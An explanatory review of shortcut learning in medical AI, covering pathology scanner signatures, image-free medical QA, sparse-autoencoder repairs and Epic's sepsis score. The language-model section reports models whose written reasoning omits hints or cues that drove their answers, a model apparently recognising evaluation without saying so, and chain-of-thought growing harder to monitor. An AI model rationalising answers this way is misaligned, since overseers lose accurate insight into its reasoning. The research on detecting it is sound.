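The amount of scanner information in a model's embeddings poorly predicted how consistent its predictions were across scanners. A simple classifier identified the scanner from all eight models' embeddings with at least 98.6% accuracy. Accuracy was lowest for Hibou-L, even though its predictions were the least consistent. In a second task, predicting whether early cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, Hibou-L was about as consistent as the best models. So predictions from the same model's embeddings depended more on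 the scanner in one task than in the other.

Comparing models that encode a patient attribute to different degrees can also show whether encoding is linked to harm. *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (2022) did this for age, with models that detect fluid around the lungs on NIH chest X-rays. Unfairness between age groups correlated only weakly with how strongly a model encoded age (magnitude 0.22). Patients with the condition were on average only three years older than those without it, so age was of little use in predicting it.

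### Whether larger training collections solve the problem

A model trained on slides from hundreds of laboratories might learn to ignore staining, and there is good evidence that scale helps. In the 2026 study, Kömen and colleagues compared 20 pathology models on PathoROB, a benchmark with 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres. BIFOLD reports that larger models trained on more diverse data did best, along with models trained on both images and text. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), which summarises an earlier version of the study, the correlation between the amount of training data and robustness was 0.69.

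*The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) also found that twelve pathology models withstood realistic changes to the images better than ordinary networks, and generalised better to dissimilar data. But the gains from size levelled off, and medium-sized models such as UNI2 and Virchow2 were at least as resilient as larger ones. Similarly, in the 2024 experiment, newer models encoded the hospital more strongly than older ones, but their classifiers held up slightly better when the training mix was moderately unbalanced.

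However, scale has not removed the hospital signature. All 20 models in the 2026 study had robustness deficits, and the hospital could still be identified from their embeddings with 88% to 98% accuracy. Phikon-v2 was meant to improve on Phikon but had a lower robustness index. The correlation with data size is hard to interpret because models trained on more data also tend to differ in design and training method. Most plausibly, larger and more varied collections make the biology more prominent relative to the hospital signature, which lowers the risk in later tasks but does not eliminate it.

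Developers have started to compete on this measure. Aignostics cites PathoROB results as evidence that Atlas 2, its model released in January 2026, is robust. The company also helped create the benchmark, so results from other groups would be more convincing.

### Explaining why two images look alike

In the pathology studies, researchers found the hospital signature because they suspected it and knew where each image came from. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) instead looked for shortcuts in pretrained models with an explanation method. Because a pretrained model doesn't output a diagnosis, the method explains why the model gives two images similar embeddings.

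The similarity of two embeddings is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. The team's method, BiLRP, uses relevance propagation to trace each of those numbers back to the pixels of its image, and then combines the two results:

*score of a pair of regions = sum over all embedding numbers of (relevance of the region in image 1) × (relevance of the region in image 2)*

If printed text raises the same embedding number in both images, BiLRP gives the two areas of text a high joint score and draws a line between them.

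The researchers applied this to PubMedCLIP, a model pretrained on medical images and their captions. They trained a COVID-19 classifier on its embeddings, using X-rays from GitHub-COVID and the NIH collection, the same combination that had misled earlier COVID-19 networks. In the pairs of positive images they show, the similarity came from text-like marks on both X-rays.

The classifier's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. It made no mistakes on the NIH images but wrongly flagged 10 of the 25 negative GitHub images (40%). This is consistent with a classifier that responds to text, which can appear in both positive and negative GitHub images. But 25 images is a small sample, and a classifier that recognised the GitHub collection by some other cue would make similar mistakes.

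The team tested the consequences more directly on everyday photographs. CLIP, a general model trained on images and captions from the internet, rated two pictures of garbage trucks as similar partly because both had a logo in the corner. Adding the logo to pictures of all eight types of truck lowered the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP from 85.0% to 80.5%.

In photographs of fish, CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins responded mainly to the people. After the researchers had kept only images that contained people, and had balanced the classes, accuracy fell by 7.5 percentage points for Barlow Twins and 3.6 for SimCLR. It also fell by 2.0 points for a network trained with labels, so some of the drop probably came from harder images.

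Kauffmann and colleagues blame the training methods more than the data. Matching pictures to captions rewards a model for reading text, and matching different crops of one picture rewards it for recognising whatever is in the centre, often a person. As evidence, they note that SimCLR and Barlow Twins used the garbage truck itself, whereas CLIP used the logo. This is suggestive, but CLIP also learned from different data, which could explain the difference.

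BiLRP does not need records of where an image came from or a later task to test, so it is one of the few explanation methods that a developer could apply to a pretrained model before anyone reuses it. However, the problems with the COVID-19 images were already well known, and earlier research had reported the logo on the garbage trucks, so neither discovery was blind. BiLRP also works best for a cue in a specific place, such as text. A hospital's stain covers the whole slide, so lines between regions might show nothing unusual.

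The team repaired CLIP by removing the internal features that responded most to text. Accuracy on trucks with the added logo rose to 85.0%, almost the same as on the original pictures. They did not try this on PubMedCLIP, and removing text features is reasonable only if no later tool needs to read text.

They found a related weakness in a simple detector of manufacturing defects, which relied partly on fine pixel noise. When they switched to a better method of shrinking the images, the noise disappeared and the share of missed defects rose from 4% to 26%. Blurring the images before training and testing restored the detector's performance.

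### Thirteen tests that disagree

*ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) presents a software package with more than 20 tests for shortcuts and evaluates 13 that need only the embeddings and labels. These 13 were applied to chest X-rays from Stanford, using seven pretrained models, and from Boston, using four. The tests covered the patient's sex, age and race, but not the hospital.

The results depended heavily on the test. A *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict an attribute from the embedding, detected sex in nine of the eleven combinations of model and hospital but never detected race. A test for clusters flagged both attributes every time. Two statistical tests flagged nothing in the X-rays, although they had found even the weakest signals that the researchers planted in artificial embeddings.

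Cajas and colleagues interpret the disagreement as a sign that sex is stored along a simple direction that a probe can find, while race is spread out in a more complicated way. This is plausible, but the number of positive tests overstates the evidence. Three of the 13 tests always reported a shortcut, even in artificial embeddings that contained none, and a fourth did so once the embeddings had 512 numbers.

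RAD-DINO is a chest X-ray model whose embeddings have 768 numbers. In the Boston data, five tests flagged race, but four of them are prone to constant false alarms, which leaves only the clustering test as possible evidence.

Requiring several tests to agree reduces false alarms but can miss attributes that the model encodes. In the artificial data, requiring at least seven tests to agree produced no false alarms. In the full set of Boston X-rays, no attribute met that threshold, although a probe could predict sex from RAD-DINO's embeddings almost perfectly.

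Among patients with no abnormal finding, five tests detected sex at the Boston hospital but only one did at Stanford, and that test always gives a positive result. The Boston group was about twice as large, which may have made the signal easier to detect. Cajas and colleagues warn that a positive result does not show that a later model relies on the attribute.

### Where to make the repair

The most direct precaution is to balance the later training data so that each hospital supplies similar proportions of positive and negative cases. This works only if the developer knows where the images came from and has enough cases of each kind.

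Developers can also correct the images or embeddings without retraining the model. In the 2026 study, Kömen and colleagues combined stain normalisation with *batch correction*, which adjusts the embeddings to reduce differences between hospitals. Errors became less common but did not disappear. De Jong and colleagues doubt that such corrections can be complete, because hospitals treat different patients. If one hospital sees more patients with advanced cancer, a correction that removes everything distinctive about its slides may also remove signs of disease.

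Retraining the pretrained model on images that vary in stain and scanner has given larger gains. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) raised the average PathoROB index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87 and reports no loss of performance in later tasks. The index apparently has a maximum of 1, so these values cannot be compared with the earlier ratio. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) also improved every model it tested, most to about 0.9. On TCGA images, however, neighbouring embeddings became slightly less likely to share a biological class. Kauffmann and colleagues recommend this kind of repair, which benefits every tool built on the model afterwards, but tools already built on the old embeddings would need retraining.

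Henriksen and colleagues kept the pretrained models unchanged and altered how they trained the final classifier. They scanned the same tissue on several machines and penalised differences between the scans in both internal features and predictions. Agreement between predictions for the same patient rose above 93% for six of the eight models. The classifier built on Virchow2 also became better at predicting spread to the lymph nodes, with its AUC rising from 0.63 to 0.73. This suggests that scanner information had been interfering with the biological signal.

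The method requires slides scanned on more than one machine, which few hospitals have. The best penalty strength also ranged from 7.5 to 150 depending on the model and task, so each new tool would probably need its own tuning data.

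## Language models: cues in text and explanations in the model's own words

Language models learn shortcuts from text much as image models learn them from X-rays. An early example comes from *natural language inference*, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models only checked whether every word of the second sentence also appeared in the first. In MNLI, a standard training collection, the second sentence did follow from the first in 2,158 of the 2,419 pairs that passed this check, or 89%. About half of the exceptions had a word such as "not" in the first sentence only, so a model could handle them with another shortcut, treating negation as a sign of contradiction.

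The researchers wrote new pairs that break the rule. For example, "the judge called the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer called the judge." Four models that did well on MNLI's own test were right less than 10% of the time on most kinds of rule-breaking pairs, while guessing would be right 50% of the time. BERT, then one of the best language models, scored 0% when the subject and object were swapped. Adding similar pairs to the training data made the failures less severe.

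The researchers thought of the cue themselves and then built a test for it, without help from any explanation method. Current language models can write out reasons for their answers, and those reasons might reveal a cue that nobody had thought of.

### Medical questions without the picture

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, tested whether leading models need the image to answer questions about medical images. They gave the models multiple-choice questions from the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM) and JAMA, with and without the images. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the six models.

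| Model | NEJM, with image | NEJM, without | JAMA, with image | JAMA, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 86.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 | 65.0 | 84.8 | 74.9 |
| OpenAI o3 | 80.9 | 67.0 | 84.8 | 82.7 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 75.9 | 66.5 | 80.5 | 78.4 |
| GPT-4o | 66.9 | 37.3 | 69.9 | 68.9 |

A good score without the image doesn't prove that a model uses a shortcut, because each question comes with a short description of the patient. Clinicians who reviewed the JAMA questions judged that most of them could be solved from the text.

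The team therefore selected 175 NEJM questions for which clinicians agreed that the image was necessary. The text of these questions contained almost no clues to the answer, and often just asked for the diagnosis. Random guessing among the five options would be right 20% of the time.

| Model | With image | Without image | Without image, options reordered | Without image, all wrong options replaced |
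|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.3 | 37.7 | 32.0 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4 | 37.1 | 33.1 | 17.1 |
| OpenAI o3 | 61.7 | 37.7 | 31.4 | 20.0 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 58.9 | 33.7 | 33.7 | 17.1 |
| GPT-4o | 46.3 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 2.3 |

Without the images, GPT-5 got 66 of the 175 questions right. Guessing would give about 35, and the difference is too large to be luck. When the researchers replaced the four wrong options with options from unrelated questions (last column), accuracy fell to the level of guessing, which suggests that the cue was in the original set of options. The models may have seen the published questions in training and recognised the set, or they may have learned how question writers choose wrong answers. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but neither cue would be available in a clinic, where doctors don't choose from five listed options.

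GPT-4o scored so low because it often refused to answer without the image, which is arguably the best response but counts as an error. The prompt's instruction to reply only with an option encouraged the other models to guess.

The evidence that models rely on the order of the options is weaker. After the options were reordered, GPT-5 answered ten fewer questions correctly without the images but eight more with them. Gu and colleagues interpret the drop as reliance on a shortcut and say that the gain may be random. With only 175 questions, both changes could be random, and o4-mini's score without images did not change.

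In another test, the team took 40 questions and swapped each image for one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. The models may have kept giving the answer they associated with the original question, but the researchers acknowledge that the new images may also have been harder to read. The rate at which each model stuck to the old answer would be more direct evidence, but accuracy alone doesn't show it. GPT-5 still scored far above 20%, so it clearly used the new image in many cases.

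Newer models can also answer from incomplete questions. In *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol was given only the answer options of text questions from a Polish medical exam and picked the right one 42.9% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Every other model in the study also beat guessing. Some of this accuracy could reflect real medical knowledge. When a question asks for the true statement, a well-informed person could also find it from the options alone, and some wrong options contain an error that shows they are wrong.

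*JMed48k* (2026) removes the images from 2,579 questions in Japanese licensing exams and counts how often each model is right both with and without the image, only with it, only without it, or neither time. These counts are more informative than the overall change in accuracy, because a drop of 10 percentage points without the images could mean that the image helped with 10% of the questions and did no harm, or that it helped with 25% and misled the model on 15%.

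Removing the whole image also makes the question unusual, which may change how a model responds. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) describes a finer test, which erases only the sign of disease and compares the model's answers for the original and edited images. If a model reports the same lesion after the erasure, its answer did not depend on seeing it. The models tested include GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5.

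### Does the written reasoning mention the cue?

When Gu and colleagues asked GPT-5 to explain answers it had given without an image, it sometimes described visual details it could not have seen. They also found correct answers with false justifications when the image was present. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

Experiments with hints can measure how often an explanation leaves out a cue that affected the answer. They examine the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before its final answer:

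1. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. They ask it again with a hint that favours a different option, such as a remark that an expert would choose C.
3. They select the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. They count how many of the written explanations in those cases mention the hint.

The hint is a planted cue. Step 3 shows that it affects the answer, as adding the hospital tag did for the X-ray models, and step 4 tests the explanation against this known influence. A model may also change its answer at random when asked twice, so a careful experiment has to estimate how often this happens and subtract it.

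The hospital tag was planted in the training data, whereas the hint is added to the input of a trained model. Hint experiments therefore test whether an influence on the answer appears in the model's stated reasoning, not whether the model learned a shortcut from its training context. A hint can also be reasonable evidence, since experts are often right. The problem is that the reader doesn't learn that the answer depended on the hint.

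Turpin, Michael and colleagues showed in 2023 that models' stated reasoning can omit such influences. In one experiment, they arranged the example questions in the prompt so that the correct answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A for the new question, but justified the choice with arguments about the question's content. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes this result as models rationalising answers that came from superficial cues.

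Chen, Benton and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 with *reasoning models*, which developers train to write long chains of thought. They used six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When the models had used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

At these rates, the absence of a cue from a model's reasoning is only weak evidence that the model didn't use it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model used a cue, and that its reasoning mentions the cue 25% of the time when the model used it and never when it didn't. If the reasoning doesn't mention the cue, the chance that the model used it falls only to 43% (0.375 ÷ 0.875). A mention is much more informative, and it has an advantage over a heatmap because the reader doesn't have to suspect the cue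 beforehand or work out what a highlighted area means.

Reasoning models may still be an improvement on other language models. *Lie to Me* (2026) summarises an experiment in which QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints substantially more often than models without reasoning training. However, the experiment used one set of questions and only hints that appeal to a model's tendency to agree with the user, so the result may not extend to other cues.

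In other experiments, researchers cut the model's reasoning short, insert a mistake or reword it, then check whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same after a mistake in an important step, the model probably did not depend on that step. These tests can expose reasoning that has no effect on the answer, but they don't identify what the answer did depend on. Even when changing the reasoning changes the answer, the reasoning may omit a cue that also affected it.

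*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for the problem without planting hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions. It might say yes both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked whether it is shorter, with a different argument each time. Something other than the stated arguments must have affected at least one answer, perhaps a general tendency to say yes. Reasoning models generally did better than other models but still produced unfaithful reasoning. This kind of test can detect the effect of an unknown cue but doesn't identify the cue.

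Written reasoning may become less useful for detecting a model's use of cues as models improve, because a model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning can also use a cue without mentioning it. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

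### Removing gender from a classifier of professions

Researchers can examine a model's internal numbers instead of relying on what it writes. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) did this to repair a classifier with a severe shortcut. They had trained it to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using data in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. Gender therefore predicted the answer perfectly, so no training example could have corrected the classifier's reliance on it.

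The classifier was a simple formula that used the internal numbers of Pythia-70M, a small language model. Single numbers inside such a model, called neurons, often respond to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that tries to split the model's internal state into parts with clearer meanings, called features. It writes the list of internal numbers *x* as:

*x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + error*

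Each *v* is a fixed direction that represents one feature, each *f* is the strength of that feature in the current text, and *b* is a constant. The team's autoencoders had 64 times as many features as there were numbers in *x*. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but penalises large values of *f*, so only a few features are active at a time. In a biography, one feature might be active on words such as "she" and "her", and another on words about hospitals.

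The repair, called SHIFT, had four steps:

1. The team estimated how much the classifier's error would change if they set each feature to zero. They kept the 67 components with the largest effects.
2. For each one, a person looked at the passages from a large text collection that activated it most strongly, and at the words it made the language model more or less likely to produce.
3. The person judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to the profession, and the team set these to zero. One of them promoted words associated with women in biographies of women.
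4. As an optional last step, they trained the classifier again on the same biased data with the 55 features still switched off.

The team tested the results on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, so a classifier that ignored gender would match the person's gender 50% of the time.

| Classifier | Profession correct | Answer matches gender | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
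| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After removing 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After removal and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Judging from its two averages, the original classifier was right about 99% of the time for male professors and female nurses, but only about 24% of the time for female professors and male nurses. After the repair and retraining, these figures were about 95% and 91%. The repaired classifier was almost as good as one trained on balanced data, although the researchers repaired it without any labelled biographies of male nurses or female professors.

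They also compared the person's choices with a method that did use the balanced data, removing the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender. Both approaches had an overall accuracy of 88.5%, but accuracy in the worst group was 62.9% with this method, compared with 76.0% when the person chose the features. The person's judgement was therefore at least as useful as the labels in this case.

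### Why the inspector could recognise the shortcut

SHIFT doesn't require anyone to name the cue in advance. The inspector only has to recognise that a feature is irrelevant to the task, which is easier than thinking of every possible shortcut. This was especially easy here because a woman's biography contains many words that reveal her gender, and almost anyone would agree that gender should not decide whether she is a professor. The list of features was also short enough to read in full.

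Other cues would be harder to judge. A feature that responds to the word "PORTABLE" on a chest X-ray reflects how ill the patient is, so one inspector might keep it and another remove it. The texture of one laboratory's tissue slides may have no description that a person would recognise. If an inspector removes a feature that belongs to the task, the classifier can get worse.

The researchers also knew what kind of feature to expect, because they had created the link between gender and profession themselves. A stronger test would give the features to someone who knew only the task, and include some classifiers without a shortcut to see how often that person removed useful features. The language model was tiny by current standards. Its autoencoders missed 1% to 15% of the variation in its internal numbers, and a cue in that remainder would stay unreadable.

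### Later evidence on sparse autoencoders

Marks and colleagues also tried to repair the classifier through its individual neurons, but could interpret almost none of them. This difficulty may not apply to larger models. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay published by the company Goodfire in 2026, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits that about 90% of the neuron responses in Qwen3-32B have one main function, and that only 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and newer models. If the estimate is right, an inspector might be able to remove a shortcut without first training a sparse autoencoder.

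However, readable neurons alone might not have been enough for the professor and nurse classifier. Marks and colleagues used the balanced data to choose the 55 neurons most responsible for predicting gender, but removing them raised accuracy in the worst group only to 41.5%. No one had to interpret the neurons for this comparison, so weak interpretation tools can't explain the poor result. Information about gender was probably spread over many more neurons in that small model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) takes the opposite view in its title, but it would take a direct test to show whether 55 neurons would be enough in a newer model.

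Research groups disagree about how useful sparse autoencoders are in practice. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results for them on practical tasks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's turn away from fully reverse-engineering models and towards problems on which it can measure progress. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) call sparse autoencoders a valuable tool and present a new version that works with averages over whole turns of a conversation. Both positions are consistent with the gender experiment, because a method can work well when a person needs to recognise and remove a few features but still be a poor choice for detecting a property that researchers have already specified and labelled.

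A newer approach describes a model's internal state in sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One turns a list of internal numbers into a description, and the other tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. Both receive a greater reward the closer the recovered numbers are to the originals. The descriptions can mention user traits that the model has inferred from the conversation, such as gender or occupation. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions also indicated that the model had recognised that it was being tested when its written output did not mention this.

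This could help someone who receives a finished model and doesn't know its history. In one benchmark, AI agents had to find out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and agents with these descriptions did better than those without. They could succeed without the model's training data, but they needed its internal numbers, which companies that sell access to a model usually keep private.

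The descriptions need checking, because training rewards them for helping to recover the numbers, not directly for being true, so the researchers confirmed their main findings with other methods. Even a true description of a user's gender doesn't show that gender affects the answer. Showing that would take an experiment like the ones with hints.

Lindsey describes a change of priorities at Anthropic similar to Google DeepMind's. The interpretability team used to work mainly towards a full account of how models operate, but now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes methods that monitor a model's internal activity directly. The team still sees an urgent need to improve, evaluate and deploy these methods.

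## Risk scores from patient records and the rules on documenting them

Some models can be understood without special tools because a person can read the whole formula. In the mid-1990s, researchers on a US project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple formula that gives each fact about a patient a fixed weight. The researchers still rejected the networks as too risky for real patients.

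The reason was a rule that another, less accurate program had learned: pneumonia patients with asthma are less likely to die. Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), explain that the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

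Suppose 11% of all pneumonia patients die, but among those who also have asthma, 5% die in intensive care and 20% would die if sent home. If the hospital has treated all its patients with asthma in intensive care, its records show only the 5% death rate. A model trained on those records correctly predicts a low risk for them, but the prediction rests on the unstated assumption that they will keep receiving intensive care. If the hospital then uses the score to decide whom to admit, it may send these patients home, where 20% would die.

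So this relation between cue and answer can fail even at the hospital where the model was trained, because using the model changes how patients are treated. An internal test can't reveal the problem, and neither can an external test at a hospital that treats patients the same way. The same is true of chest drains on X-rays, although a drain is at least visible in the image.

The researchers could have removed asthma from the networks' inputs, but they worried that the networks might have learned other such rules that nobody could see. For example, pregnant women might also receive more intensive treatment, so a network might recommend sending them home.

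### Reading the formula term by term

Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets with a *generalised additive model*, which adds up separate contributions from each fact about the patient:

*log odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + f(age, cancer) + …*

In logistic regression, each *f* is a straight line. Here it can be a curve of any shape. The model learns the curve from the data, and a person can view it as a graph. A few terms combine two facts, because the effect of one can depend on the other. Cancer, for example, affects the risk differently at different ages. The pneumonia model had 46 single terms and 10 pairs.

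A baseline of −2.2 corresponds to a 10% chance of dying. Being over 85 adds about 0.35, which raises the chance to 14%. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least another 1, which raises it to 30% or more. Anyone can check these steps. The graphs show the model's actual calculation, whereas a heatmap only summarises one.

The team trained the model on 9,847 patients and tested it on 4,352. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for random forests, a method that combines many decision trees, and 0.843 for logistic regression. The 1990s networks had beaten logistic regression by only about 0.02 on these data, so using a readable model sacrificed little accuracy here. The result is weaker evidence about X-rays, where a single pixel means nothing on its own.

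The asthma graph again showed a lower risk. A doctor can correct this by setting the term to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. The researchers already knew about the asthma pattern, so finding it again was a weak test of the method. The model also showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, patterns that had gone unnoticed in the original project. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, earlier and more intensive care, but had not confirmed it.

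Other graphs reflected how doctors and nurses kept records. Patients without a result for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, had a lower predicted risk, probably because doctors rarely order the test for people who look healthy. Heart rate was recorded as 0 for 91% of patients, meaning it was normal or nobody had measured it. The model was thus partly using doctors' judgement of how ill each patient was.

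Readers notice a rule about asthma because it contradicts what they know, but they would probably accept a misleading rule that agreed with their expectations. The graphs also show associations, not causes, and would change if the team retrained the model with different inputs. Retraining without asthma might shift part of its effect to the terms for wheezing or chronic lung disease. Setting the asthma term to zero in the finished model avoids this shift, but does not change what those other terms have already learned.

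A model's size also limits how much of it people can review. The team built a second model, with more than 4,400 terms, to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. In the paper, they examined only the six most important terms for each of three patients.

### A sepsis score at hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early antibiotics can save lives, so many hospitals use software to look for warning signs. Epic Systems built one of the most common tools. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic's record software is used in 56% of US hospitals and health systems. Epic trained the first version of its sepsis tool on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The tool gives each patient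 a score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 to 20 minutes.

This version of Epic's sepsis model was a logistic regression, which made it readable, like the pneumonia model. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, Epic said its customers' administrators could see the full formula and inputs. But the model was proprietary, and hundreds of hospitals were using it before outside researchers published what they described as its first independent validation.

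Wong, Otles and colleagues' *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested Epic's sepsis score on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. The score's AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents. At the hospital's alert threshold of 6, the score flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

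The score flagged 6,971 stays and identified 843 cases, but in 660 of those cases the patient received antibiotics in time anyway. The other 183 patients were treated late, about one for every 38 flagged stays.

Epic replied that the threshold was low and suited a team that wanted to check many patients, and that hospitals should tune the tool before use. It also said the score might have helped the 183 patients, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. That last point is fair, but the threshold does not explain the low AUC, because AUC does not depend on a threshold. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed even more cases.

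Different definitions of sepsis explain more of the discrepancy. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis. Singh does not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but he considers the question it addressed less useful.

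### Did the score follow the doctors?

The first version also used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders blood tests and antibiotics. Those orders enter the record and can raise the score, triggering an alert about a condition the doctor already suspects.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much of the score's accuracy came before such orders, looking for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures and lactate (a blood test that can indicate poor circulation). They used 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 4.9% with sepsis. For each stay they took the highest score within a given period, then repeated the analysis with shorter periods.

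| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any of the orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the score is no better than guessing. A flagged patient was about as likely to have sepsis as any patient in the hospital. In 85% of sepsis cases, doctors had placed at least one of the orders before the criteria were met. If a test includes all predictions made until the criteria are met, the score's correct flags include many patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis.

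Less information is available early in a stay, so the drop from 0.62 to 0.47 can't be attributed to doctors' orders alone. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Lack of early information could therefore account for about 0.09 of the 0.15 drop in the AUC of Epic's score, and the score's use of doctors' decisions could account for the rest.

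Taking the highest score may also have lowered the AUC in the last row. Patients who developed sepsis met the criteria after a median of 5 hours, whereas the others stayed for a median of 86 hours. Patients observed for longer have more chances of a high score, which could push the AUC below 0.5. The study is good evidence that the tool gave little early warning at this hospital, but weaker evidence of how much it relied on orders. A more direct test would be to delete the antibiotic orders from the records and recalculate the scores.

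Results elsewhere were mixed. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a median warning time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments. Epic's director of nursing told Healthcare IT News (*Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*) that emergency patients with sepsis at MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, got antibiotics almost an hour sooner with the tool. Even an inaccurate score can help if it makes staff check patients earlier, so AUC alone doesn't show how a score affects care.

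### What Epic changed

Epic released a second version in 2022. Epic had begun work on it in February 2021, before the Michigan study appeared, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. The new version uses the international Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reported that Epic also began to recommend training the model on each hospital's own data before use. The new model combines many decision trees, so it is harder to interpret than the old formula.

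Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the updated model on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, each of which had first tuned it to its own data. The table shows each system's results at the threshold that caught 60% of its sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUC before sepsis | AUC before the first order | Threshold | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
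|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 0.82 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 0.89 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 35 | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at all four, and excluding scores that came after a doctor's order lowered the AUC by only 0.01 to 0.03. But Sepsis-3 as applied here counts only patients who received both cultures and antibiotics. If doctors never suspected sepsis in a patient who had it, the study counts that patient as sepsis-free, so it can't show whether the model finds cases that doctors miss. The hospitals were also acting on the model's alerts, which could have led doctors to order the tests that define a case.

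A silent test avoids that second problem. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the new version during 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing clinicians the scores. The AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on the definition of sepsis, and was 0.89 for Sepsis-3.

That figure includes many easy comparisons. About 68% of the visits were by emergency patients who went home without being admitted, and few of them had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC for Sepsis-3 was 0.75.

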